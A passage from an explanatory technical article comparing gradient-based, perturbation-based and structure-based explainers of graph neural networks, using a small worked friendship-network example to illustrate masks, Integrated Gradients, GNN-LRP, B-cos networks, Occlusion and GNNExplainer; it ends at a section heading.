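# Gradient-based, perturbation-based and structure-based explainers of graph neural networks: what each family identifies

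## What does an explainer of a graph neural network return?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from a graph, which consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. So can a social network, or a record of payments in which transactions connect through shared addresses and accounts. A GNN can predict a property of one node (such as whether a transaction is fraudulent), whether an edge exists, or a property of the whole graph (such as whether a molecule causes mutations).

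A graph neural network outputs a label or a number, which doesn't identify the edges and features that led to it. An explainer scores parts of the graph by their importance to the prediction. Some explainers compute the scores from derivatives of the output, some remove or weaken parts of the graph and measure how the output changes, and some use only the graph's structure.

### Message passing and the computation graph

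Suppose a GNN predicts which sport Ana will take up from only two kinds of information: who is friends with whom, and who already likes which sports. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) use a similar friendship network to illustrate *GNNExplainer*, one of the earliest explainers built for GNNs. Each person has two features, one for ball games and one for water sports. In each layer of the GNN, a person's new state is their old state plus the sum of their friends' states.

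| Person | Friends | Features (ball, water) | State after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cleo | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Ben | Ana, Dan | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cleo | Ana | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dan | Ben, Eve | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Eve | Dan | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

The second layer repeats the step. Ana's state becomes (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 2), and the network predicts a ball game. Dan is not Ana's friend, but Dan's taste for ball games reached Ana's state through Ben. Without it, the result would have been a 2–2 tie.

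This exchange between neighbours is message passing. Ying and colleagues describe a layer in three operations. The layer computes a message for each pair of connected nodes, aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and combines the aggregate with the node's own previous state. Real networks also multiply by learned weights and apply nonlinear functions, which the example leaves out. The common designs differ mainly in how they aggregate. A graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each neighbour's contribution by the degrees (numbers of edges) of the two nodes (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). A graph isomorphism network (GIN) takes a plain sum, and a graph attention network (GAT) weights the neighbours by learned attention scores.

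Eve had no effect on Ana's prediction because she is three hops away and two layers carry information only two hops. The nodes and edges that can affect a prediction form its computation graph, which here consists of Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan and the three friendships among them. Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that this graph, its features and the trained model fully determine the prediction, so an explainer need not search elsewhere. For a prediction about the whole graph, the computation graph is the union of every node's computation graph, which is usually the entire graph.

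An edge can carry messages in more than one layer. Ben's state flows to Ana in layer 1 and again in layer 2. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) therefore unrolls the computation graph, with a separate copy of each node for every layer. Most explainers work on the input graph and give the edge from Ben to Ana a single score for both layers. A few, such as GraphMask, give it one score per layer.

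### One prediction, after training

All of this concerns input-level explanation, often called instance-level or local, which accounts for one prediction on one graph. A model-level explanation describes what the network responds to in general. For instance, XGNN generates artificial graphs to maximize the score of a chosen class, without using any particular input graph.

The explainers are also post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained network without changing its weights. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) reserve "interpretable" for models such as decision trees, whose workings a person can follow directly. In their terms, a GNN is at best "explainable", a black box that post-hoc methods might make understandable.

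Before scoring an explainer, an evaluator must also choose which label its explanations should account for. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a framework for comparing explainers, separates explanations of the model, which account for the label the network predicted, from explanations of the phenomenon, which account for the true label. If the network wrongly predicts sailing for somebody who takes up basketball, an explanation of the model has to identify the evidence for sailing. When the prediction is correct, both kinds of explanation account for the same label.

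### Masks and the masked graph

The usual form of the answer is a mask, an array of scores that has the same layout as the input. With $N$ nodes and $d$ features per node, a GNN's input consists of an adjacency matrix $A$ of size $N \times N$, which has a 1 wherever an edge exists and a 0 elsewhere, and a feature matrix $X$ of size $N \times d$. Amara and colleagues define an explanation as an edge mask $M_E$, sometimes together with a node-feature mask $M_{NF}$. The masks act on the input by elementwise multiplication and yield a masked graph:

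$$A_S = M_E \odot A, \qquad X_S = M_{NF} \odot X.$$

Running the network on the masked graph tests the explanation. If the mask gives the edge between Ben and Dan a 0 and every other edge a 1, Ana's result falls from (3, 2) to (2, 2) and ball games no longer lead. If the feature mask deletes the water column for everybody, the result is (3, 0). Because the mask is multiplied by $A$, an entry that is 0 in $A$ stays 0 whatever the mask holds. A mask can therefore never show that a missing edge mattered, even though a network may well have based its prediction on a person having no friends who sail.

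The documentation of *torch_geometric.explain*, the explanation module of the standard GNN library PyTorch Geometric, describes masks with one score per node, one score per feature shared by all nodes, or one score for every feature of every node. For Ana's circle, these masks have five, two and ten scores respectively. The edge mask has one score per directed edge, and since the library stores each friendship as two directed edges, the four friendships get eight scores. GNNExplainer learns a feature mask with one score per feature, shared by all nodes. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for every feature of every node and evaluates these scores separately from the edge scores.

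Hardly any explainer returns every type of output. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, GNNExplainer scores edges and features, PGExplainer scores only edges, GraphLime only features, Grad-CAM only nodes, and GNN-LRP whole walks. Comparisons tend to concentrate on edges. He, Rafiey and colleagues treat all node features as equally important, and Longa and colleagues omit feature explanations because single features reveal little about the graph's topology. Much of the published evidence about which explainer is best therefore concerns edge masks.

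A soft mask holds scores between 0 and 1, and a hard mask holds only 0s and 1s. When the network runs on the masked graph, a score of 0.5 on the edge between Ben and Dan lets half of Dan's state through, and Ana's result is (2.5, 2). The training graphs contained no half-strength friendships. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem: any value other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain. Hard masks avoid this problem, but an optimiser cannot adjust them in small steps because each edge is either kept or dropped. As a compromise, some methods, including PGExplainer, use approximately discrete masks, whose values are close to 0 or 1 and can still be trained by gradient descent.

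### Cutting a mask down to size

A mask that scores several thousand edges is no use to a reader, and two explainers are hard to compare when their explanations differ in size. Researchers therefore cut masks down before showing or evaluating them. Amara and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

- **Sparsity** removes a fixed percentage of the edges. At a sparsity of 70%, a computation graph of 20 edges keeps 6 and one of 2,000 keeps 600, so the size of the explanation depends on the data.
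- **Threshold** keeps every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value. Here the size depends on the explainer. A cut at 0.5 keeps everything from a method whose scores run from 0.6 to 0.9, and nothing from a method whose best edge gets 0.4, even if both rank the edges identically.
- **Top-k** keeps the k highest-scoring edges. This is the cut that they chose for their own experiments, mostly with k = 10, because it caps the size regardless of graph and method.

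After the cut, they either keep the remaining scores as a soft mask or set every positive score to 1, which makes the mask hard and discards the ranking among those scores.

Top-k selection usually counts an undirected edge as two directed ones, so the top ten directed edges may cover only five connections. Amara and colleagues therefore distinguish a directed from an undirected version of top-k. In a two-layer network, only the direction from Dan to Ben can affect Ana, so a well-designed explainer will score the reverse direction at zero.

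Negative scores, which some methods give to edges that count against the prediction, are harder to handle. In PyTorch Geometric's *explanation.py*, which performs the cuts, top-k ranks scores by signed value, so an edge at −0.9 ranks below an edge at 0.01, although it may be the strongest evidence against the prediction. The same file builds the explanation from edges with scores above zero and the complement, the graph without the explanation, from edges with scores of exactly zero. A negative edge in a signed mask that has not been cut therefore belongs to neither. Methods that square their scores, as the simplest gradient method does in the account of Yuan and colleagues, avoid this but mix supporting and opposing evidence.

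### Turning node scores into edge scores

Many explainers score nodes, and a comparison of edge masks has to convert them. Amara and colleagues give each edge the average of the scores of the two nodes it connects. This can change an explainer's answer before anybody judges it. Suppose that an explainer assigns Ana 0.9, Dan 0.7, Ben 0.1 and Cleo 0. The averages are:

- Ana–Ben: (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5
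- Ana–Cleo: (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45
- Ben–Dan: (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.4

A top-2 cut then keeps the edge to Cleo, whom the explainer rated irrelevant, and drops the edge to Dan, whom it ranked second. The target node's score contributes to the scores of all its edges, whether or not they are important.

Longa and colleagues convert in the opposite direction, giving each node the average score of its edges, because node-based explainers were more common in their selection. This penalises edge-based methods instead. For example, a node with one decisive edge at 1 and nine irrelevant edges at 0 gets a score of 0.1. For PGExplainer, *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) instead passes each edge's score to its source node, on the reasoning that an important edge must be carrying important information from that node.

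Some methods can avoid conversion. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, can score nodes or, if the network accepts edge weights, edges. Longa and colleagues test the two versions as separate explainers, while Amara and colleagues derive the edge mask from node-feature scores. Two benchmarks of "Integrated Gradients" can therefore evaluate different edge masks, and a converted mask may perform poorly because of the averaging.

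### Three families or four

Amara and colleagues sort the methods they test into three groups. The gradient-based (or feature-based) group contains Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The perturbation-based group contains Occlusion, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX. The structure-based group contains Distance and PageRank. Distance favours edges close to the target node, and PageRank scores edges by a random walk that keeps restarting at the target.

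The older taxonomy of Yuan and colleagues has four branches for input-level methods: gradients/features, perturbation, decomposition and surrogate. It has no place for Distance or PageRank, since every branch covers methods that examine or query the trained model. Longa and colleagues later added a branch for explainers that generate the explanation step by step, and He, Rafiey and colleagues added one for explainers that search through subgraphs. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a chemistry benchmark, has a "graph-specific" group. The table compares four of the classifications, with a dash where a source does not place the method. The labels conflict for CAM, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX.

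| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Amara and colleagues | Longa and colleagues | He, Rafiey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | decomposition | – | – | decomposition |
| Class activation maps (CAM) | gradients/features | – | decomposition | decomposition |
| Grad-CAM | gradients/features | gradient | gradient | – |
| Occlusion | – | perturbation | – | perturbation |
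| PGM-Explainer | surrogate | perturbation | surrogate | surrogate |
| SubgraphX | perturbation | perturbation | perturbation | search |
| PageRank, Distance | – | structure | – | – |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this until it reaches the input. The shares are meant to add up to the original score. LRP uses no derivatives, but it passes the score backward through the model's weights, as backpropagation does with gradients, and Nerini and colleagues list it with the backpropagation methods. For the same reason, it can count as gradient-based in the three-way grouping. He, Rafiey and colleagues note that earlier work outside graphs had already unified several decomposition and gradient methods.

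Class activation mapping (CAM) multiplies each node's final state by the last layer's weights for the predicted class. It works only for networks that average all node states and then apply one linear layer. In such a network, those weights are the gradients of the class score with respect to the node states, up to a constant factor, so CAM also belongs to the gradient family, even if a taxonomy classifies it elsewhere. Grad-CAM uses these gradients to extend the method to other networks.

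Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, deletes one edge, runs the network again, and records the change in the output. GNNExplainer is also perturbation-based, even though it finds its mask by gradient descent, because it trains the mask to alter the input and measures the effect on the output.

Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the GNN's behaviour near one input and take the explanation from that model. They do not all belong to one of the three families. PGM-Explainer repeatedly changes the features of random nodes, records whether the prediction gets worse, and fits a Bayesian network to the records, so Amara and colleagues reasonably call it perturbation-based. GraphLime fits none of the three families, since it takes the neighbouring nodes unchanged, with the GNN's predictions for them, and selects the features that best account for those predictions. *B-XAIC Dataset* cautions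 that surrogate explanations are faithful to the surrogate and may be wrong about the GNN wherever the surrogate cannot imitate it.

Nerini and colleagues call GraphSHAP and SubgraphX "structural methods" and describe them as examining neighbourhoods and subgraphs. SubgraphX returns a connected piece of the graph, but it is perturbation-based because it finds that piece by running the network on many candidates and comparing the outputs. In the three-way grouping, a structure-based explainer uses only the graph. Distance and PageRank would therefore give Ana's friendships the same scores even if somebody retrained the network to predict her taste in music or replaced its weights with random numbers.

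## How do gradient-based explainers score edges and features?

Gradient-based explainers compute their scores from the trained network, unlike Distance and PageRank. They run the network on the input graph, pick one number in its output, and pass a signal from that number backward through the layers to the inputs. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights, but an explainer keeps the weights fixed and computes its scores from the signal that reaches the inputs.

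For Ana, a convenient number is the margin between ball games and water sports, $z = 3 - 2 = 1$.

### Derivatives with respect to node features

Saliency, the simplest method, is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. For feature $k$ of node $i$,

$$S_{ik} = \left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial X_{ik}}\right|.$$

The derivative of the output with respect to a node feature measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes. One backward pass computes the derivatives for every feature of every node, so the node-feature mask needs no further passes. Versions of the method differ in how they reduce a node's row of derivatives to one score. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019), an early application of these methods to graphs, takes the squared length of the row, while Longa and colleagues take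 its largest absolute entry.

Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's actual value, $X_{ik} \cdot \partial z / \partial X_{ik}$. The two methods disagree about Ana's circle:

| Person | Features (ball, water) | Derivatives of $z$ | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 0) | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |
| Ben | (1, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| Cleo | (0, 1) | (2, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Dan | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
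| Eve | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Saliency ranks Ana first, although her features are all zero and contributed nothing. It does so because the margin would change more if she took up a sport than if any friend did. Baldassarre and Azizpour saw the same effect in a network that predicts who catches a disease from whom. When used to explain why a healthy person became infected, Saliency gave a high score to that person's own initial health. The score correctly measures sensitivity, but most people would not call initial health the cause of the infection.

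The Input×Gradient scores add up to 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which equals $z$. The scores always add up to $z$ in a linear network without constant terms, but usually don't once the network has such terms.

### Signed scores and absolute values

Cleo's −2 means her taste for water sports counted against a ball game. Ranking by signed score puts Ben first, Dan second and Cleo last, while ranking by absolute value puts Cleo level with Ben and Dan behind them. If an evaluator keeps Ana and her two top-ranked contacts, the signed mask keeps Ben and Dan and the network still predicts a ball game, while the absolute mask keeps Ben and Cleo, which produces a 2–2 tie.

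Signed scores are therefore suited to finding evidence that supports a prediction, while absolute values are suited to finding whatever moved the output in either direction. The sign also depends on the chosen output. Explaining water minus ball instead would flip every sign in the table but leave the absolute values unchanged.

When an explainer adds up signed scores, positive and negative values can cancel. A node with one feature at +2 and another at −2 gets a total of 0, the same as a node that has no effect on the output.

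### Derivatives with respect to edges

The feature matrix has no entries for edges, and an ordinary edge is either present or absent, so there is nothing to differentiate. The usual solution is to give every edge a weight $\omega$ that multiplies its message, set all weights to 1, and take the derivative there. He, Rafiey and colleagues define the edge gradient this way:

$$\mathrm{Grad}(i,j) = \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_{ij}}\right|_{\omega = 1}.$$

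With such weights on Ana's friendships, the margin becomes

$$z = 2\,\omega_{\text{Ben→Ana}} + \omega_{\text{Ben→Ana}}\,\omega_{\text{Dan→Ben}} - 2\,\omega_{\text{Cleo→Ana}}.$$

The edge gradients are 3 for Ben→Ana, 1 for Dan→Ben, −2 for Cleo→Ana, and 0 for the other five directed edges. An explainer can also give each layer its own copy of each edge weight. The gradient for Ben→Ana is then 1 in the first layer, where the edge carries only Ben's taste, and 2 in the second, where it also carries Dan's.

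Edge gradients can be computed only if the network accepts edge weights. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that without edge features, or with identical ones, no gradient reaches the connections, even though the existence of a connection is information. They propose collecting scores at the intermediate message-passing steps instead. The common alternative is to score each edge by averaging the scores of its two nodes. Averaging the Input×Gradient scores gives 1 for Ana–Ben and 1.5 for Ben–Dan, which reverses the order that the edge gradients gave. Unless the evaluator first removes the edges outside the computation graph, Dan–Eve gets 0.5, although Eve cannot affect the prediction.

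Even when a network has edge weights, an edge's gradient can depend on where its weight enters. In a GCN or a GAT, the weight can enter before or after the normalisation by degree or attention. Suppose that a node averages three incoming messages, 5, 2 and 2. If the weights enter after the averaging coefficients are fixed, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are 5/3, 2/3 and 2/3. If they enter before, so that a weaker edge also counts for less in the average, the derivatives are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The last two are now negative because those edges' messages pull the average down.

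In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ranked edges both ways with Integrated Gradients (described below). They then removed the top-ranked edges, either by deleting them and recomputing the normalisation or by silencing only their messages. The choice made no difference for GIN, which sums without normalising. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture that used GCN or GATv2 (a revised GAT), each ranking caused the larger drop in output under the kind of removal that matched how it was built. An "edge gradient" for GCN or GATv2 is therefore ambiguous unless it is specified where the weight enters.

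### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A derivative describes the network at a single point, where the output can be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so Saliency, Input×Gradient and the edge gradient all give the only input a score of 0.

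On a graph, the problem appears when evidence is redundant. Suppose a fraud detector's score rises by 1/3 for each fraudulent neighbour, up to a maximum of 1, and a transaction has ten such neighbours. The gradient is then 0 for all ten edges.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input $x$:

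$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the result is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. To score edges, *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022), which predicts tumour stage from tissue samples, sets all edge weights to $\alpha$ and raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_e}\right|_{\text{all weights} = \alpha} d\alpha.$$

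In the fraud detector, the score stops rising at $\alpha = 0.3$, so each of the ten edges gets 0.1. For Ana, the scores are 2.5 for Ben→Ana, 0.5 for Dan→Ben and −2 for Cleo→Ana.

These scores add up to 1, the difference between the margin with all friendships and the margin with none. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The plain edge gradients add up to 2, because Dan's influence passes through two edges and each one counts it in full.

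In practice, a sum over discrete steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking completeness and adding steps if it fails. Completeness concerns only the total, and Di Mauro and colleagues note that it does not guarantee that the individual edge scores or their order are correct.

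Many ways of dividing up the output satisfy completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues add further requirements. An input that changes the output by itself must get a non-zero score (sensitivity), and two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores (implementation invariance). They argue that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only Integrated Gradients treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and gives other sets of requirements that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

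For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over all orders of adding the inputs, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between a network's score for an input and its score for a baseline, so the explanation depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, they set all features of atoms and atom pairs to zero. In one molecule, the bonded pairs then accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. They also used Integrated Gradients to find a flaw in another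 version of the network. Several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully mix information between atoms and pairs.

*WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of 14 networks that detect patterns in molecules, also uses an all-zero baseline, and justifies this by confirming that every network detects no pattern in the all-zero input. Not every study checks this. An all-zero row may mean "no atom type", which never occurs in a real molecule, or it may be ordinary data. Ana's real features are (0, 0), so a zero baseline gives her a score of 0 in any network, even one that relies heavily on her having no sport yet. Input×Gradient also gives her a score of 0.

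In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) compared baselines of zeros, uniformly random values and the input plus Gaussian noise, using a three-layer GCN. They erased the features of the highest-scoring nodes and measured how far the predicted probability fell. With the zero baseline, the probability rose on all four synthetic datasets and on three citation networks, so the erased features had been lowering it.

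The paper's own variant replaces the straight line with shortest paths in the graph. Each path starts at a distant node and steps towards the target, so every intermediate feature vector belongs to a real node. The variant did better on most datasets, but sometimes only slightly, as on one where it scored 0.0233 against 0.0212 for the random baseline. It satisfies completeness only for each path separately. The paper's theoretical objection, that a straight line through the features is ill-posed on a graph, seems too strong, because feature values are ordinary numbers and the line between two feature matrices is well defined. The practical concern is that the network was not trained on the inputs along that line.

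### A path through fractional edges

That concern is stronger for edges. Between its ends, the path gives every friendship a fractional strength, which creates the same "introduced evidence" problem as soft masks. The path starts from a graph with no edges, and the network may respond strangely to isolated nodes. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, warn that this baseline changes the graph's degree statistics, which can distort the scores of a network that depends on degree.

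They also identify a bias against long paths. While the upper edges are only partly present, they weaken the signal to the edges below. Dan→Ben shows this on a small scale, with a score of 0.5 although deleting the edge changes the margin by 1. If information has to cross a chain of $L$ edges and the output is the product of their weights, each edge gets

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{L-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{L}.$$

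An edge that delivers equally important information directly gets a score of 1. A top-k mask will therefore select direct neighbours ahead of a distant node that mattered just as much. Completeness does not prevent this, because the scores along the chain still add up to its full share.

### Clipped signals: Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation

Two older methods from image recognition change the backward pass. Let $u$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and $g$ the signal that reaches it in the backward pass.

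- The ordinary gradient passes $g$ on if $u > 0$.
- Deconvolution passes $g$ on if $g > 0$.
- Guided Backpropagation passes $g$ on only if both are positive.

Both methods clip negative gradients to keep only the features that excite the output. Longa and colleagues describe the clipped gradients as noise, but these gradients can carry evidence. Take $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ again, at $x = 0.5$, where the derivative is 1. The signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so both methods discard it and give $x$ a score of 0. They miss any feature that raises the output by switching off an inhibiting neuron. Saturation also affects them, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that both violate sensitivity.

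In the infection example, Guided Backpropagation correctly identified the neighbour who passed on the disease, but it gave very little importance to the edge between the two people.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores the network's hidden states instead of its inputs. Let $H_{ik}$ be entry $k$ of node $i$'s state in the last message-passing layer. In the version that Yuan and colleagues describe, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output for each entry over all $N$ nodes and uses the averages as weights:

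$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial z}{\partial H_{ik}}, \qquad L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k H_{ik}\Big).$$

The result is one non-negative score per node. Yuan and colleagues call the method a heuristic because it assumes that a node's final state reflects the importance of that node's input. By the last layer, the state also contains information from neighbours several hops away.

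They also hold that Grad-CAM cannot explain predictions about single nodes. This is effectively true in the last layer, where only the target's own state influences its prediction, so every other node would score 0. Longa and colleagues make it possible to explain node predictions by using each node's own gradient instead of the average and allowing any layer. Their formula gives Ben 2 and everyone else 0 when applied to the first layer of Ana's network. Dan scores 0 because his contribution is already included in Ben's state.

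### Relevance propagation and walks

On graphs, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) usually adds up all the shares of the output score that arrive at a node, which hides the routes they took. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, keep the routes apart. Their method, GNN-LRP, scores walks, which are sequences of nodes with one step per layer. For a GCN, the share that neuron $j$ of node $J$ gets from node $K$ along a walk $J \to K \to L \dots$ is

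$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\dots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w).$$

Here $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the connection, $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the learned weight. The fraction is neuron $j$'s share of the total input to neuron $k$. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions and makes the scores less noisy.

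In Ana's network, where staying in place also counts as a step, eight walks end at Ana and five have non-zero scores:

- Ben → Ana → Ana: 1
- Ben → Ben → Ana: 1
- Dan → Ben → Ana: 1
- Cleo → Ana → Ana: −1
- Cleo → Cleo → Ana: −1

Adding up the walk scores by starting node gives the Input×Gradient scores, and adding up the scores of all walks that use a given friendship gives that friendship's edge gradient. The individual walks also show that Dan mattered only through Ben, which neither set of sums shows on its own.

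GNN-LRP illustrates why LRP fits the gradient family. With $\gamma = 0$, it reduces to a nested form of Input×Gradient. For other values, Schnake and colleagues rewrite the forward pass so that its output stays the same but ordinary automatic differentiation returns the LRP scores. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP, unlike gradients, violates implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different scores.

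Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP on seven models by adding nodes to an empty graph, most relevant first, and by removing the least relevant nodes from a full one. GNN-LRP came first or joint first in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and GNNExplainer did best in the other, on a sentiment task. The gain over $\gamma = 0$ was large on VGG-16, a deep image network treated as a GNN. These are the developers' own tests, and the scoring let walk-based methods use their extra information about combinations of nodes.

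Scoring each walk takes one forward and backward pass, and the number of walks grows exponentially with network depth. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) presents algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial time. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) presents a faster way to score whole subgraphs.

### Changing the model so that attribution is exact

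All of these methods take the trained network as it comes. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, change the network instead. They replace the usual combination of a linear step and a ReLU with a B-cos transform, whose output for an input $x$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 1 is

$$\|x\| \cdot |\cos(x, w)|^{B} \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x, w)).$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear step. With a larger $B$, the output is high only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. The transform equals a matrix times the input, where the matrix itself depends on the input, and sums of such transforms keep this form. A whole network that aggregates by summing therefore satisfies

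$$\hat{y} = W(X, A)\,x,$$

where $x$ holds all node features in one long vector. Each entry of $W$ times its feature is that feature's contribution, and the contributions add up to the prediction without a baseline, a path or any approximation. One forward and one backward pass suffice.

Groß and colleagues compared the explanations with those for an ordinary GIN of the same size. They used the Jaccard index, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure the overlap between the highest-scoring nodes and the nodes known to determine the label.

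| Dataset | B-cos | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif (synthetic shapes) | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene (molecules) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| MNIST-75sp (digit images as graphs) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Each B-cos explanation took about 1 millisecond, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for Integrated Gradients. Accuracy, measured by F1 score, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73 on two chemistry datasets, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on the digits.

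The comparison changes both the explainer and the network. Integrated Gradients was applied to the ordinary GIN, which may rely less on the known nodes, so the gap does not measure how badly Integrated Gradients explains a given model. A ReLU network without constant terms permits a similar exact decomposition, and Groß and colleagues attribute the advantage to the alignment between weights and inputs instead. Even an exact contribution does not predict the effect of deleting a node, because the matrix $W$ changes with the input.

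In the digit experiment, a black region has brightness 0 and could never contribute, so Groß and colleagues added a second feature equal to 1 minus the brightness. The method only works for networks that aggregate by summing. It scores nodes and their features but not edges, so an edge mask would again require a conversion.

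## How do perturbation-based explainers arrive at a mask?

Unlike gradient-based explainers, perturbation-based ones run the trained network on changed versions of the input and compare the outputs. Even a small graph can be changed in an enormous number of ways, so the main task in these methods is choosing which changes to try.

### Occlusion

Occlusion tests each edge separately by deleting it. He, Rafiey and colleagues write the score of an edge $e$ as

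$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = \Phi(G) - \Phi(G \setminus e),$$

where $\Phi(G)$ is the network's output on the graph $G$. Ana's margin for ball games over water sports is 1. Without the message from Ben to Ana it is −2, so Ben→Ana scores 3. Without Dan→Ben it is 0, which gives a score of 1. Without Cleo→Ana it rises to 3, which gives −2. These scores equal the edge gradients, because the margin in this small network changes at a constant rate as any one edge weight falls from 1 to 0. Nonlinear functions and normalisation usually break the match.

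Occlusion deletes edges one at a time to produce a signed edge mask. Blanking out features instead gives a node mask or a feature mask. The method uses only the network's outputs, but a computation graph with 2,000 edges takes 2,001 runs, while one backward pass gives all the edge gradients. In a GCN, deleting an edge also rescales the remaining messages, so the score depends on whether the removal includes this rescaling.

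Saturation is a problem here too. In the fraud detector, three fraudulent neighbours are enough to bring the score to its maximum, so deleting one of ten changes nothing and all ten edges get 0, as they do from the gradient. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore consider erasure search, which looks for the largest set of edges that can be removed without changing the prediction. They reject it because it takes too much computation: a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ subsets of edges, more than a million for 20 edges.

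### GNNExplainer: the objective

GNNExplainer replaces this search with an optimisation. Ying and colleagues look for the small subgraph $G_S$, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. $H(Y)$ is the same for every candidate subgraph because the trained network is fixed, so the task is to find the subgraph that gives the least uncertain prediction when the network runs on it alone.

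Low uncertainty does not guarantee the same answer, though. Suppose Ana's network turns its margin $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

| Friendships kept | Margin | Probability of ball game | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben, Ben–Dan, Ana–Cleo | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Ana–Ben, Ben–Dan | 3 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Ana–Cleo | −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.13 |

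Keeping only Cleo makes the network more certain than the full graph does, but it becomes certain of water sports, not the label to be explained. The last column avoids this by using the negative logarithm of the probability of the label to be explained, which is high when the network gives that label a low probability. Ying and colleagues optimise this cross-entropy in practice and present it as the version for users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class.

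### GNNExplainer: from subgraphs to a soft mask

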